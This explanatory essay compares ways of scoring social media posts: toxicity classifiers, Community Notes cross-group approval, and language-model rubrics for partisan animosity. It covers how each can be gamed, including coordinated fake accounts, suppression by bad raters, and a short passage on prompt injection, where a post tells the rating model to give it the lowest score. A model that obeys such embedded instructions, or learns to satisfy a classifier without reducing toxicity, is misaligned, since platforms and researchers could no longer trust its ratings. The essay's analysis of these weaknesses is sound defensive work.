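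In Jia's second experiment, GPT-4 and the annotators agreed slightly less than chance would predict about which posts supported undemocratic practices. Yet average animosity differed by only 0.36 degrees between participants whose feeds were based on GPT-4's ratings and those whose feeds were based on the annotators' ratings. The benefit evidently didn't depend on recognising undemocratic practices correctly.

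Conversely, a classifier that recognised every post like A would be a valid measure of support for undemocratic practices, but if such posts made up 1% of a feed, demoting them might have no detectable effect on the average user. Demoting them could still be worthwhile, for example to keep a call to ignore the courts from spreading during a disputed election, but an experiment that measured average attitudes wouldn't detect that benefit.

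Usefulness and validity overlap when a score is meant to predict an effect on readers. If a high score means that a post "would promote" partisan animosity, then that interpretation is supported when people who are shown more high-scoring posts become colder toward the other party. The experiment on X provides some evidence of this effect, but not that the same posts promote undemocratic practices or violence.

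Researchers could test what the borrowed scale adds by randomly assigning users to four feeds that demote equal numbers of posts. The first would select posts using only the questions about hostility, the second using only those about undemocratic practices and violence, the third using a toxicity score, and the fourth at random from political posts. If the toxicity feed reduced animosity as much as the hostility feed, a platform that wanted to reduce animosity could use whichever score was cheaper or easier to explain. The researchers would also have to ask users about their support for democratic rules, and include enough posts like A for the second feed to demote.

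## How each kind of score can be gamed

The feed experiments couldn't show how authors would respond if a platform ranked everyone's feed by one of these scores. Authors would soon notice what raised or lowered their reach.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its better-known form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose a platform has 100 hostile posts a day and its classifier flags 80. If users reword 40 of the flagged posts to avoid the flag but keep them just as hostile, the classifier will flag only 40. Measured hostility will halve, but the platform will still have 100 hostile posts a day, and the classifier's recall will have fallen from 0.8 to 0.4.

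A score is gamed when it improves but the quality it stands for doesn't. Someone who deletes an insult because a filter penalises insults isn't gaming the filter, because its purpose is to make posts politer. Authors can game a score by changing their wording, and raters can do it by coordinating their votes. Developers who train a model against a score can cause the same problem unintentionally, because training reinforces whatever improves the score. For example, if they used the Haiku toxicity labels described earlier as a reward, a model could learn to avoid the word "you".

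### Misspelled insults and polite contempt

In 2017, soon after Perspective's launch, Hosseini and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that misspelling an abusive word could sharply lower a comment's score, although readers still recognised the word. This worked because early classifiers depended heavily on familiar spellings. Jigsaw's later models process text character by character, so such tricks are mostly of historical interest.

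Polite contempt is harder to catch than misspelled insults. Developers can add misspellings to the training data, but they can't list every way of being condescending. For example, someone could replace Post B, the string of insults about accepting the vote count, with "Someone should explain the vote count slowly to the other party's supporters, since arithmetic is difficult for them." This is still disrespectful and could make people leave, so it is toxic by Jigsaw's definition. But it contains no insulting word, so a classifier has to recognise the sarcasm to score it correctly.

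Post A, the courteous call to ignore the other party's judges, isn't toxic, so the classifier is right not to flag it. But a platform that demotes only toxic posts gives people who want to undermine the courts a reason to write just as politely. The feed could become more polite without containing fewer undemocratic proposals.

Authors can also learn from the score itself. The comment software mentioned earlier warns people when a draft scores above 0.8 and lets them rewrite it. Some will reconsider what they wanted to say, while others will change one word at a time until the warning disappears. The final score doesn't show which of these an author did.

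### When the filter also grades the model

Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and that the AI company Cohere used a related method. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic. A classifier finds 70 and misses 30 that are politely worded. After filtering, 30 of the remaining 930 texts (3.2%) are toxic. If the trained model writes toxic text at the same rate and the developer grades it with the same classifier, the measured rate could be zero, because the model has learned only the kinds of toxicity that the classifier misses.

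The filter also removes harmless text because of Perspective's biases, which leaves a model with fewer examples of African-American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs. A 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African-American English and text that mentions minority identities. Perspective scores can't show this loss because they measure only whether a model's answers look toxic.

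Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar loss in 2021. They also found that after strong measures to reduce toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. Goodhart's law would predict this. Once developers have removed most of the text that the classifier correctly identifies as toxic, false alarms make up a larger share of what it still flags.

The same circularity affects research on toxicity classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who used Perspective to label training data, trained new models on the labels, and tested those models against Perspective's scores. A model that copies Perspective's mistakes does well on such a test. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a measuring instrument must be independent of what it evaluates, and recommend human labels for new evaluations. Replacing Perspective with a language model wouldn't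 solve the problem if developers used that model as both filter and judge.

### Accounts that only appear to disagree

Cross-group approval is harder to fake than a count of likes, because a thousand accounts that always vote together count as one side. But Community Notes infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, and an attacker can choose those ratings. In *Gaming Consensus* (July 2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues examined how far coordinated accounts could exploit this to create what they call synthetic consensus. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern there.

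The assumed attacker controls several eligible accounts, can rate any note, and has X's public code and its rating data, which appear after 48 hours. The accounts first build rating histories that make them look like people with different viewpoints, then support the same note. In a simulation with real data up to January 2025, 100 such accounts rated 100 notes each. The software placed them between −0.4 and +0.4 on its viewpoint scale, a range that covers both sides of the main political divide.

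Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings would lift a note above the basic publication threshold of 0.40. They used notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. The table shows the share of notes that would need fewer than ten extra ratings.

| Note's score before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
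| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% is for accounts with more extreme positions than the simulated ones reached. For the positions they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. Neither figure is the share of false notes that an attacker could publish, because an accurate note that divides the two sides can also score below the median. All the notes that raters had clearly rejected (those with scores below −0.05) needed at least ten extra ratings.

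The calculation also showed that a vote against a note can improve its score. With the raters' positions fixed, the software in effect fits a line to the ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and the note's score is the line's height at the centre. If the existing raters cluster at −0.5 and like the note, a "not helpful" rating from someone at −1 tilts the line and can raise its height at the centre.

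Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, which covers a month of phone service for ten accounts at $3 each and ten ratings at 5 cents each. This is probably too low for a first attempt, because it leaves out the ratings that build each account's history. At the same rate, 100 of these per account would add $50. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old before they can rate. But attackers can reuse the accounts, and even several times the estimate would be a small sum for a political campaign or a government.

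When the Oversight Board advised Meta on expanding the company's version of Community Notes, it warned that armed groups and governments could manipulate ratings to make propaganda look legitimate. It recommended that Meta at first leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and that it not introduce notes during crises or long conflicts.

### What X does about it

The study tested only the core formula, and X's deployed system has other protections. According to Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, X has publicly described its efforts to prevent coordinated manipulation. Selvam and colleagues discuss several of these defences:

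- X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns. It can drop their ratings or check how much a note's score changes without them.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Notes that then score too low have to collect more ratings.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the main divide.

Requiring support from each side adds little protection here, because the attacker's accounts already appear to come from both. Looking for similar patterns across accounts should work better, especially if the same accounts support one note after another. An attacker who uses each group of accounts only once leaves less evidence but has to pay for new accounts.

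In response to the study, X also began recalculating each note's score using only ratings from contributors it had asked to rate. It blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can use all ten of their accounts to rate a chosen note, but can't make X invite those accounts. If X invited a random 1% of contributors, Selvam and colleagues calculate that the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost of the attack to about $3,000.

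That figure comes from a cost model, and the 1% is illustrative. The study did not measure in the field how many manipulated notes the new check stops or how many good notes it delays. Later ratings from genuine contributors can still take a poor note down, but it may already have been visible during the hours when most people saw the post.

### Enough bad raters can defeat the filter

Attackers may also want to keep good notes hidden. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful. Each dataset had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Even with honest raters and no polarization, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes. In a small test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%, so many of the errors in the larger datasets probably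 came from too few ratings per note.

The researchers then added "bad raters" who marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X's code removes people whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time, and this filter worked when there were few bad raters. Above about 12%, the bad raters changed the final verdicts, so their ratings matched and the filter kept them.

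When bad raters targeted only notes that leaned to one side, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes. Notes on the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

These percentages are for an attack on the whole system, or on half of it. X's data from June 2025 contain 1,153,498 raters, so 12% would be about 138,000 accounts, although very active attackers would need fewer. By contrast, Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of well-placed votes could push many individual notes below the threshold. The simulations omit most of X's other defences and assume that bad raters always know which notes are helpful, which real attackers wouldn't. It is therefore unclear how close X is to such a breakdown, but the filter is still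 vulnerable because raters are assessed against verdicts that they help to decide.

### Writing for the rubric

Unlike Perspective, a language model that applies a rubric is vulnerable to prompt injection. Someone can write a post containing text that the model treats as an instruction, such as a request for the lowest rating. This risk applies to any score from a language model, whether the definition comes from a survey or from Jigsaw. Jia and colleagues name the risk and call for safeguards, but they didn't test it. In the later experiment on X, the software sent up to ten posts to the model together, so an instruction in one post could in principle have changed the ratings of others.

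A writer can lower a post's score without any technical trick by changing its tone. An angry version of Post A might read: "Our governors must ignore the crooked clowns the other party put on the bench!!!" Under Jia and colleagues' original rules, this post totals between 19 and 23, depending on the ratings that the rules leave undefined. The polite version totals between 9 and 11, so the change in tone lowers the total by at least eight points without changing the proposal. The reduction is fair for partisan animosity, because the insults are gone, but not for undemocratic practices, where the angry post gets a 3 and the polite one has no clear rating.

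The yes-or-no questions used on X are less sensitive to tone, but the threshold of four attitudes can also be gamed. An author can split a message that expresses five attitudes into one post with three and another with two, and neither will count as AAPA. The platform could prevent this by scoring whole threads or by treating a call for violence as serious on its own.

Publishing a rubric makes this easier, because authors can read the rules and, if they have access to the same language model, test a draft before they post it. Keeping the rubric secret would offer some protection, but authors could still learn from which posts lose reach, and outsiders could no longer find faults such as the gap that Post A falls into. X faces the same choice. Selvam and colleagues write that the company can't make its algorithm's behaviour much harder to predict without becoming less open, and their own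 study depended on that openness.

A published rubric can also encourage better writing. If the features it lists are the ones that make a post harmful, an author who avoids them has done what the platform wanted. Counting exclamation marks wouldn't achieve this, because authors could delete them and leave the hostility in place. Asking whether a post proposes ignoring a court is harder to game, because the author has to drop the proposal or hide it so well that some readers will miss it too.

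### Are borrowed scales harder to game?

A scale's success in many surveys doesn't show that it is hard to manipulate, because most respondents have little reason to try. Someone who tells a researcher that officials should obey court rulings gains nothing by it, and the answer affects only an average. Some people do try to make a good impression or give the answer that favours their party, and others answer carelessly. These errors differ from those an author introduces by rewriting a post to reach more readers.

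Personality tests have a similar problem, because job applicants tend to describe themselves as more conscientious than people who take the same test with nothing at stake. A questionnaire can therefore be accurate in research and less so in hiring, even with the same questions and kind of respondent. When a platform turns a survey into a rubric for content, it changes both the incentives and what is scored, so evidence that respondents answered honestly doesn't show how authors will behave.

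The borrowed scale may still be more difficult to game, because the specific proposals it names are harder to disguise than a swear word. But a team that wrote its own definition could include the same proposals. Any resistance to gaming would come from choosing features that authors can't remove without changing the message, whatever the source of the definition.

Researchers could test how easily each score can be gamed by paying people to rewrite posts so that they score well without losing their meaning, and having other people judge whether the meaning survived. They could then compare how often the rewrites succeed against a toxicity classifier and against a survey-derived rubric.

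### Checking the score from outside

The scores also differ in what an attacker has to control and in how a platform could discover the gaming.

| Score | What an attacker has to control | What an attacker can examine first | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The wording of a post | A draft's score, if the classifier is public | Readers judge a random sample of low-scoring posts |
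| Approval from real votes | Accounts with suitable rating histories | X's code, and its ratings after 48 hours | Randomly chosen people from both sides rate the same items |
| Approval predicted by a language model | The wording of a post | A draft's score, if the model and prompt are public | Members of both parties rate the posts |
| Survey-derived rubric | The wording of a post | A draft's score, if the model and prompt are public | Specialists rate a sample, and users answer the original survey |

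Forging approval is much harder than changing one's own wording, because it requires accounts, time and coordination. Readers may therefore trust real votes more, so a false note that appears to have support from both sides could do more damage than one rude comment that slipped past a filter. Designers lose the protection of real votes when they use a language model to predict approval.

An independent survey can reveal some kinds of gaming. If AAPA scores fall for a year but users are no warmer toward the other party than a control group that saw the ordinary feed, authors may have learned to express the same hostility in ways that the rubric misses. The survey can't identify the posts responsible, and there could be another explanation, such as the score having been only weakly related to warmth from the start.

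Surveys also need many participants to detect a partial loss. In the experiment on X, demoting AAPA posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer. If gaming halved that benefit, a simple comparison would need about 7,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. This assumes that thermometer answers vary about as much as they did in Jia's second experiment, where the standard deviation was 23. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce the number, but a platform would still be slow to notice gradual gaming.

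A thermometer question is of little use for Community Notes, because a manipulated note can be false without changing how anyone feels about a party. Truong and colleagues point out that a campaign against one side's notes should be detectable, since fewer of them get published. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to about 1%. But detecting this requires knowing which side each note favours, and the algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during an attack, so they call for outside validation. General sabotage is even harder to detect because it affects both sides, so someone has to check the quality of the notes independently.

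Users can game surveys too. If a platform demoted posts whose readers reported cold feelings, some users would learn to report cold feelings after reading posts they wanted to hide. To keep the survey an independent check, the platform would have to choose respondents at random and make sure that no single answer affected the ranking of a particular post.

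## Who chooses the objective and who accepts it

Even a valid score that nobody can game reduces the reach of some people's posts, and those people can fairly ask who decided that it should.

A decision can be legitimate in two senses. The people who made it may have had a justified right to make it, or the people it affects may accept it. Either can be true without the other. Users may accept a feed only because they don't know how it works, and they may resent a rule that a platform had the right to set. Surveys can measure whether people accept a decision, but they can't settle who has the right to make it.

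### Owners, voters and experts

Jigsaw wrote the definition of toxicity and hired people to apply it. A newspaper that uses the resulting scores has a good claim to set the rules for its own comment section, since readers can comment elsewhere. That claim weakens as more websites, researchers and AI developers adopt the same definition, because people who never dealt with Jigsaw have fewer ways to avoid it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the reputations of Google and Wikimedia made Perspective credible before anyone had validated it.

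Supporters of cross-group approval can point to a procedure in which contributors vote, the same formula applies to both sides, and no official decides which notes are right. But X wrote the formula and chose the threshold, so the voters decide on individual notes under rules set by the company.

Researchers who borrow an attitude scale rely on expertise. Jia and colleagues write that drawing on social science is far more productive than starting again, and they call their approach "top-down". The megastudy that supplied their questions and the later experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues both passed peer review at *Science*, which is a reason to trust their methods. But knowing how to measure partisan animosity doesn't give political scientists a special right to decide that everyone's feed should reduce it.

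The effects didn't differ significantly between the parties, which helps their case, since a feed that softened only one side would look like a political weapon. But the experiment on X had only 425 Republicans, divided among four groups, and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Three objections to the borrowed scale

Users never agreed to the goal. Jia and colleagues reply that existing feeds already embed values, mostly unstated. They are right, so the same objection applies to engagement ranking, but that doesn't justify adopting another goal without users' agreement.

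A better reply is to let users choose. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people set the weight of each value in their own feed. *Alexandria* (2025) goes further with a library of 78 values, which a language model turns into ranking objectives using a method adapted from Jia and colleagues. It argues that a feed has to balance many competing values instead of optimising one at a time.

Letting users choose the objective solves the problem of consent for those who make a choice. It works less well for a goal like reducing partisan animosity, because the people who most enjoy attacks on the other party are probably the least likely to choose to see fewer of them, and their hostility affects others. A platform must also pick a default for users who never open the settings.

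The scale may not fit other countries. Its questions refer to "the other party", which has no clear meaning where five or six parties share power. Opposition to bipartisan cooperation is one of the eight variables, but a party that refuses to form a coalition with one that wants to abolish elections may be protecting democracy. Even in the United States, Jia and colleagues excluded people who leaned toward neither party. A team elsewhere would have to rewrite the questions, test them on people and then test the rules on local posts.

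The most serious objection is that anger can be a proper response to injustice. Consider another invented post.

**Post C:** "They closed every polling station in our part of town. The party that did this should be ashamed!!!"

Post C's author is angry about one of the undemocratic practices on the scale. Under Jia and colleagues' original rules, emotion alone earns at least a 2 on six of the eight variables, so Post C totals at least 14. Post A, the polite proposal to ignore the other party's judges, totals 9 to 11. A feed that used these rules would rank Post C, which complains about a violation of democratic rules, below Post A, which proposes one.

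The yes-or-no questions used on X are fairer to Post C because they don't count emotion separately. Post C would probably get a yes for disliking opposing partisans and perhaps another for taking a stance on a controversial issue, which would leave it below the threshold of four. Toxicity scores raise a similar problem. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments in which people discuss encounters with racism.

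### Does AAPA flag one party more often?

Before the experiment on X changed any feeds, AAPA posts made up a somewhat larger share of political posts in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats'. But Piccardi and colleagues grouped these posts by the reader's party, not the author's. A Republican's feed can contain Democrats' attacks on Republicans, so the difference doesn't show whose posts the classifier flags.

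Counting the flags on posts by each party's supporters would be a start, but unequal counts can have two very different causes. Suppose each group writes 1,000 political posts.

| | Posts that really are AAPA | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates, party 1 | 300 | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Equal error rates, party 2 | 200 | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Unequal error rates, party 1 | 200 | 180 | 160 | 340 |
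| Unequal error rates, party 2 | 200 | 180 | 80 | 260 |

In the first pair, the classifier catches 90% of each party's AAPA posts and wrongly flags 10% of its other posts. Party 1 gets more flags because its supporters write more AAPA posts. In the second pair, supporters of the two parties behave identically, but the classifier wrongly flags 20% of party 1's other posts and only 10% of party 2's. The totals are the same in both pairs. To tell the pairs apart, researchers would need to know the party of each author in a sample of posts and have people from both parties label those posts.

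Asking both parties mirrored survey questions doesn't guarantee equal results. In Jia and colleagues' first experiment, Republicans averaged 20.5 out of 100 on support for undemocratic practices and Democrats averaged 12.7. If posts reflect these attitudes, an accurate classifier would flag more Republican posts as supporting such practices. The balance can also shift with events, as it did in the Polarization Research Lab's survey when Republican support for ignoring court decisions rose in early 2025.

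Which party's posts score as more toxic depends on which texts a platform scores. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of X during an electoral period, found a median toxicity of 0.144 for Republican-leaning posts and 0.129 for Democratic-leaning ones. In replies to the other side, Democratic-leaning users had the higher median, at 0.263 against 0.237. These medians are far below the thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8 that many users of toxicity scores choose, so they don't show which side would lose more posts to a filter.

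In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), a language model labelled 1,360 of the study's posts as right-leaning and 904 as left-leaning. Without knowing how many misleading posts each side wrote, we can't tell from these counts whether Community Notes contributors treated the sides equally.

### Visible warnings and invisible demotion

Jia and colleagues asked participants whether the mock feed threatened users' freedom to express themselves, and whether it tried to manipulate them, pressure them or decide for them. They averaged the four answers into a perceived-threat score from 1 to 7. People whose feed blurred anti-democratic posts behind content warnings scored significantly higher than people who saw any other feed. The difference was large for both the engagement feed (d = 0.72) and the downranking feed (d = 0.75). Downranking or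 replacing posts did not raise perceived threat.

In their summary, Jia and colleagues attribute the concern about warnings to conservatives. Their analysis is less clear, because the difference between the parties' reactions to the feeds fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

Participants in the downranking group saw an ordinary list of posts, with no sign that someone had judged them. Jia told Northeastern University that in the later experiment on X, "basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking." People can hardly object to a decision they don't know about, so the low perceived threat is evidence that users accept the resulting feed, but not that they accept someone's right to rank it this way. That makes it a weak reason for a platform to demote posts quietly instead of labelling them. A fairer test would explain the ranking to participants before asking them about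 it.

Jia also stressed that the team had not removed any posts, because removal might raise concerns about censorship. The distinction matters, since anyone who looked up a demoted post could still read it. But the software moved each AAPA post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in fifth place with a score of 4 fell 200 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so most people whose posts were demoted would notice little difference between demotion and removal from the feed.

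### A veto for each side

Cross-group approval is appealing in a divided country because neither side can publish a note by outnumbering the other, and neither has to trust a fact-checker the platform chose. But each side can block notes it dislikes, including accurate ones. If one side spreads more falsehoods than the other, it benefits more from this veto.

Only the groups that the algorithm distinguishes get a veto. Community Notes uses a single dividing line, so people who differ in another way, such as along the second division that Andreou and Sirivianos found, have no guaranteed say. Revel and colleagues use basketball to illustrate the opposite problem. If Celtics and Knicks fans agree only on posts about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams, ranking by cross-group approval may fill the feed with posts about him and push down what most fans came to read.

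Community Notes contributors volunteer and mostly choose what to rate. The formula compensates when one side supplies more raters, but it can't correct for which kinds of people volunteer on each side. If mainly committed partisans sign up, they may block notes that most Democrats and most Republicans would have found helpful. A platform could reduce this problem by paying a random sample of users to rate notes, although it would then need to persuade them to do it carefully.

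The evidence on public acceptance is fairly good. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 1,810 Americans. Participants on both sides of politics considered community notes more trustworthy than simple labels that marked a post as misleading. The advantage came mainly from the explanation in the notes, not from greater trust in community fact-checkers. This supports telling people why a post is wrong, which a platform could do without cross-group approval. It gives little support for using cross-group approval to rank a feed, where readers see no explanation.

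Other companies have copied the idea. Besides Meta's version, YouTube began testing viewer-written notes in 2024, and TikTok introduced a similar feature, Footnotes, in the United States in 2025. Revel and colleagues add that Facebook has used cross-group approval to rank comments, and that Pol.is and Remesh, two services for collecting public opinion, use it to select statements. Adoption shows that companies accept the method, but their reasons may have as much to do with cost and political pressure as with what users think. Meta announced its version at the same time as the end of its professional fact-checking programme in the United States.

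### Whom the top comments leave out

A comment section that highlights only what both sides like may leave many people with no highlighted comment they agree with. Revel and colleagues at Meta measured how often this happens and tried to correct it with justified representation, a fairness condition from voting theory.

Suppose a platform has n users and highlights k comments. By proportion, a group of n/k users is large enough to deserve one of the k places. The condition requires that whenever all members of a group at least this large approve of the same comment, at least one of them also approves of a highlighted comment.

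In their illustration, six users are split into reds and blues, and the platform picks three comments. The three with the most cross-group approval all appeal to the same red user and the same blue user. The other two reds agree on a comment, and so do the other two blues, but neither comment makes the list. Six users divided by three comments is two, so each pair is large enough that justified representation requires the list to include something for it.

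This is a modest requirement. If 60 people approve of one set of ten comments and 40 approve of a completely different set, the ten most popular comments include none that the 40 approve of. Replacing one of the ten with a comment the 40 like would satisfy the condition, although a proportional list would give them four.

Revel and colleagues tested the condition on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble, from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments by three different scores:

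- **Engagement** counted how many participants approved of a comment.
- **Cross-group approval** took the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants.
- **Bridging attributes** averaged seven of Jigsaw's text scores, including curiosity, compassion, reasoning and respect.

They then selected eight comments again, this time with a procedure that first covers every sufficiently large group and fills the remaining places by score. A participant counts as unrepresented if they approve of none of the eight. To measure how much the correction lowered the total score, they divided the original total by the total after correction, so 1 means no loss.

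| Score | Questions that met the condition without correction | Unrepresented before | Unrepresented after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 30% | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Cross-group approval | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Bridging attributes | 100% | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Cross-group approval left out nearly as many people as engagement did. Revel and colleagues suggest this is because it measured agreement among only three political groups, while a thoughtful, respectful comment may appeal to a wider range of people. Text scores represented participants best, even though they ignored votes.

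A price of 1.06 means that the corrected list kept about 94% of its cross-group approval. In theory, it could have kept as little as an eighth. The loss is limited when opinions fall into a few groups, each united behind some comment, because one comment per group then satisfies the condition. With three groups and eight places, five places remain for the highest-scoring comments, so the price can't exceed 8/5, or 1.6. In the experiment, at most two comments were needed to satisfy the condition.

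The price of 1.18 for bridging attributes is misleading because those lists already satisfied the condition for all ten questions, so leaving them unchanged would have given a price of exactly 1. The price was higher because the procedure is a shortcut that adds representative comments without checking whether the original list already satisfies the condition. The added comments did halve the small share of people left out.

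The votes are also uncertain, because each participant rated only a few comments and Remesh's software estimated the rest. If it overestimates approval of long comments, bridging attributes would look more representative than they are, because long comments also tend to score higher on those attributes. Nobody has yet tested the corrected lists on live users.

Representation can conflict with a borrowed scale, though Revel and colleagues didn't test this. If an eighth of the participants approved of Post A and of nothing else on the list, the representation condition would require the platform to include it. A platform that used the AAPA questions to exclude such proposals would be deciding that some widely held views don't deserve a place. That may be the right decision for calls to violence, but it needs a better justification than experts' ability to measure the attitude.

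### When one company owns the measure

Perspective's closure at the end of 2026 shows how little say users have when a single company owns a measure. Hundreds of research teams relied on the service, but Jigsaw could end it without their agreement, and had already retrained the model without reliably telling them. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models for each language, its rating guidelines and its remaining data on scores. Without these, nobody will be able to examine the tool that researchers used for a decade of findings.

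They propose ten requirements for whatever replaces it.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| **Technical** | |
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind every result, and keep a fixed version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that construct stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and report when this information is missing |
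| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| Multilinguality | Test every language separately and publish each result |
| **Governance** | |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Let outsiders audit the model, its training data and the rating instructions |
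| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Have independent auditors check the tool continually, and publish their findings and the resulting changes |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service by leaving |

Hartmann and colleagues consider seven of these relevant to any measuring instrument, so the seven can also be used to judge the alternatives to toxicity scores. Community Notes does well on transparency because X publishes its code and ratings, but it depends on X as completely as Perspective depends on Jigsaw. A rubric based on a published survey is easier to keep using if its model is withdrawn, because anyone can apply the same rules with another model.

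Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, is a precedent for handing over a tool instead of closing it. It began at Meta and moved in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit organisation. Hartmann and colleagues want three scholarly associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent working group that could take over retired tools in the same way.

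The two main obstacles are privacy and funding. A tool that uses information about who is speaking to whom has to process more personal data, and publishing details about raters could expose them. Nobody has found a lasting source of money, and Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost. A single research grant wouldn't be enough, because a classifier needs new checks whenever language changes.

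A working group of academics would be independent of Google, but it wouldn't automatically represent the people whose comments it scores. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements mostly reflect researchers' priorities, and they want affected communities to test them. They don't expect those communities to agree on what is toxic, and they ask that a successor record who disagreed and about what instead of averaging the judgments.
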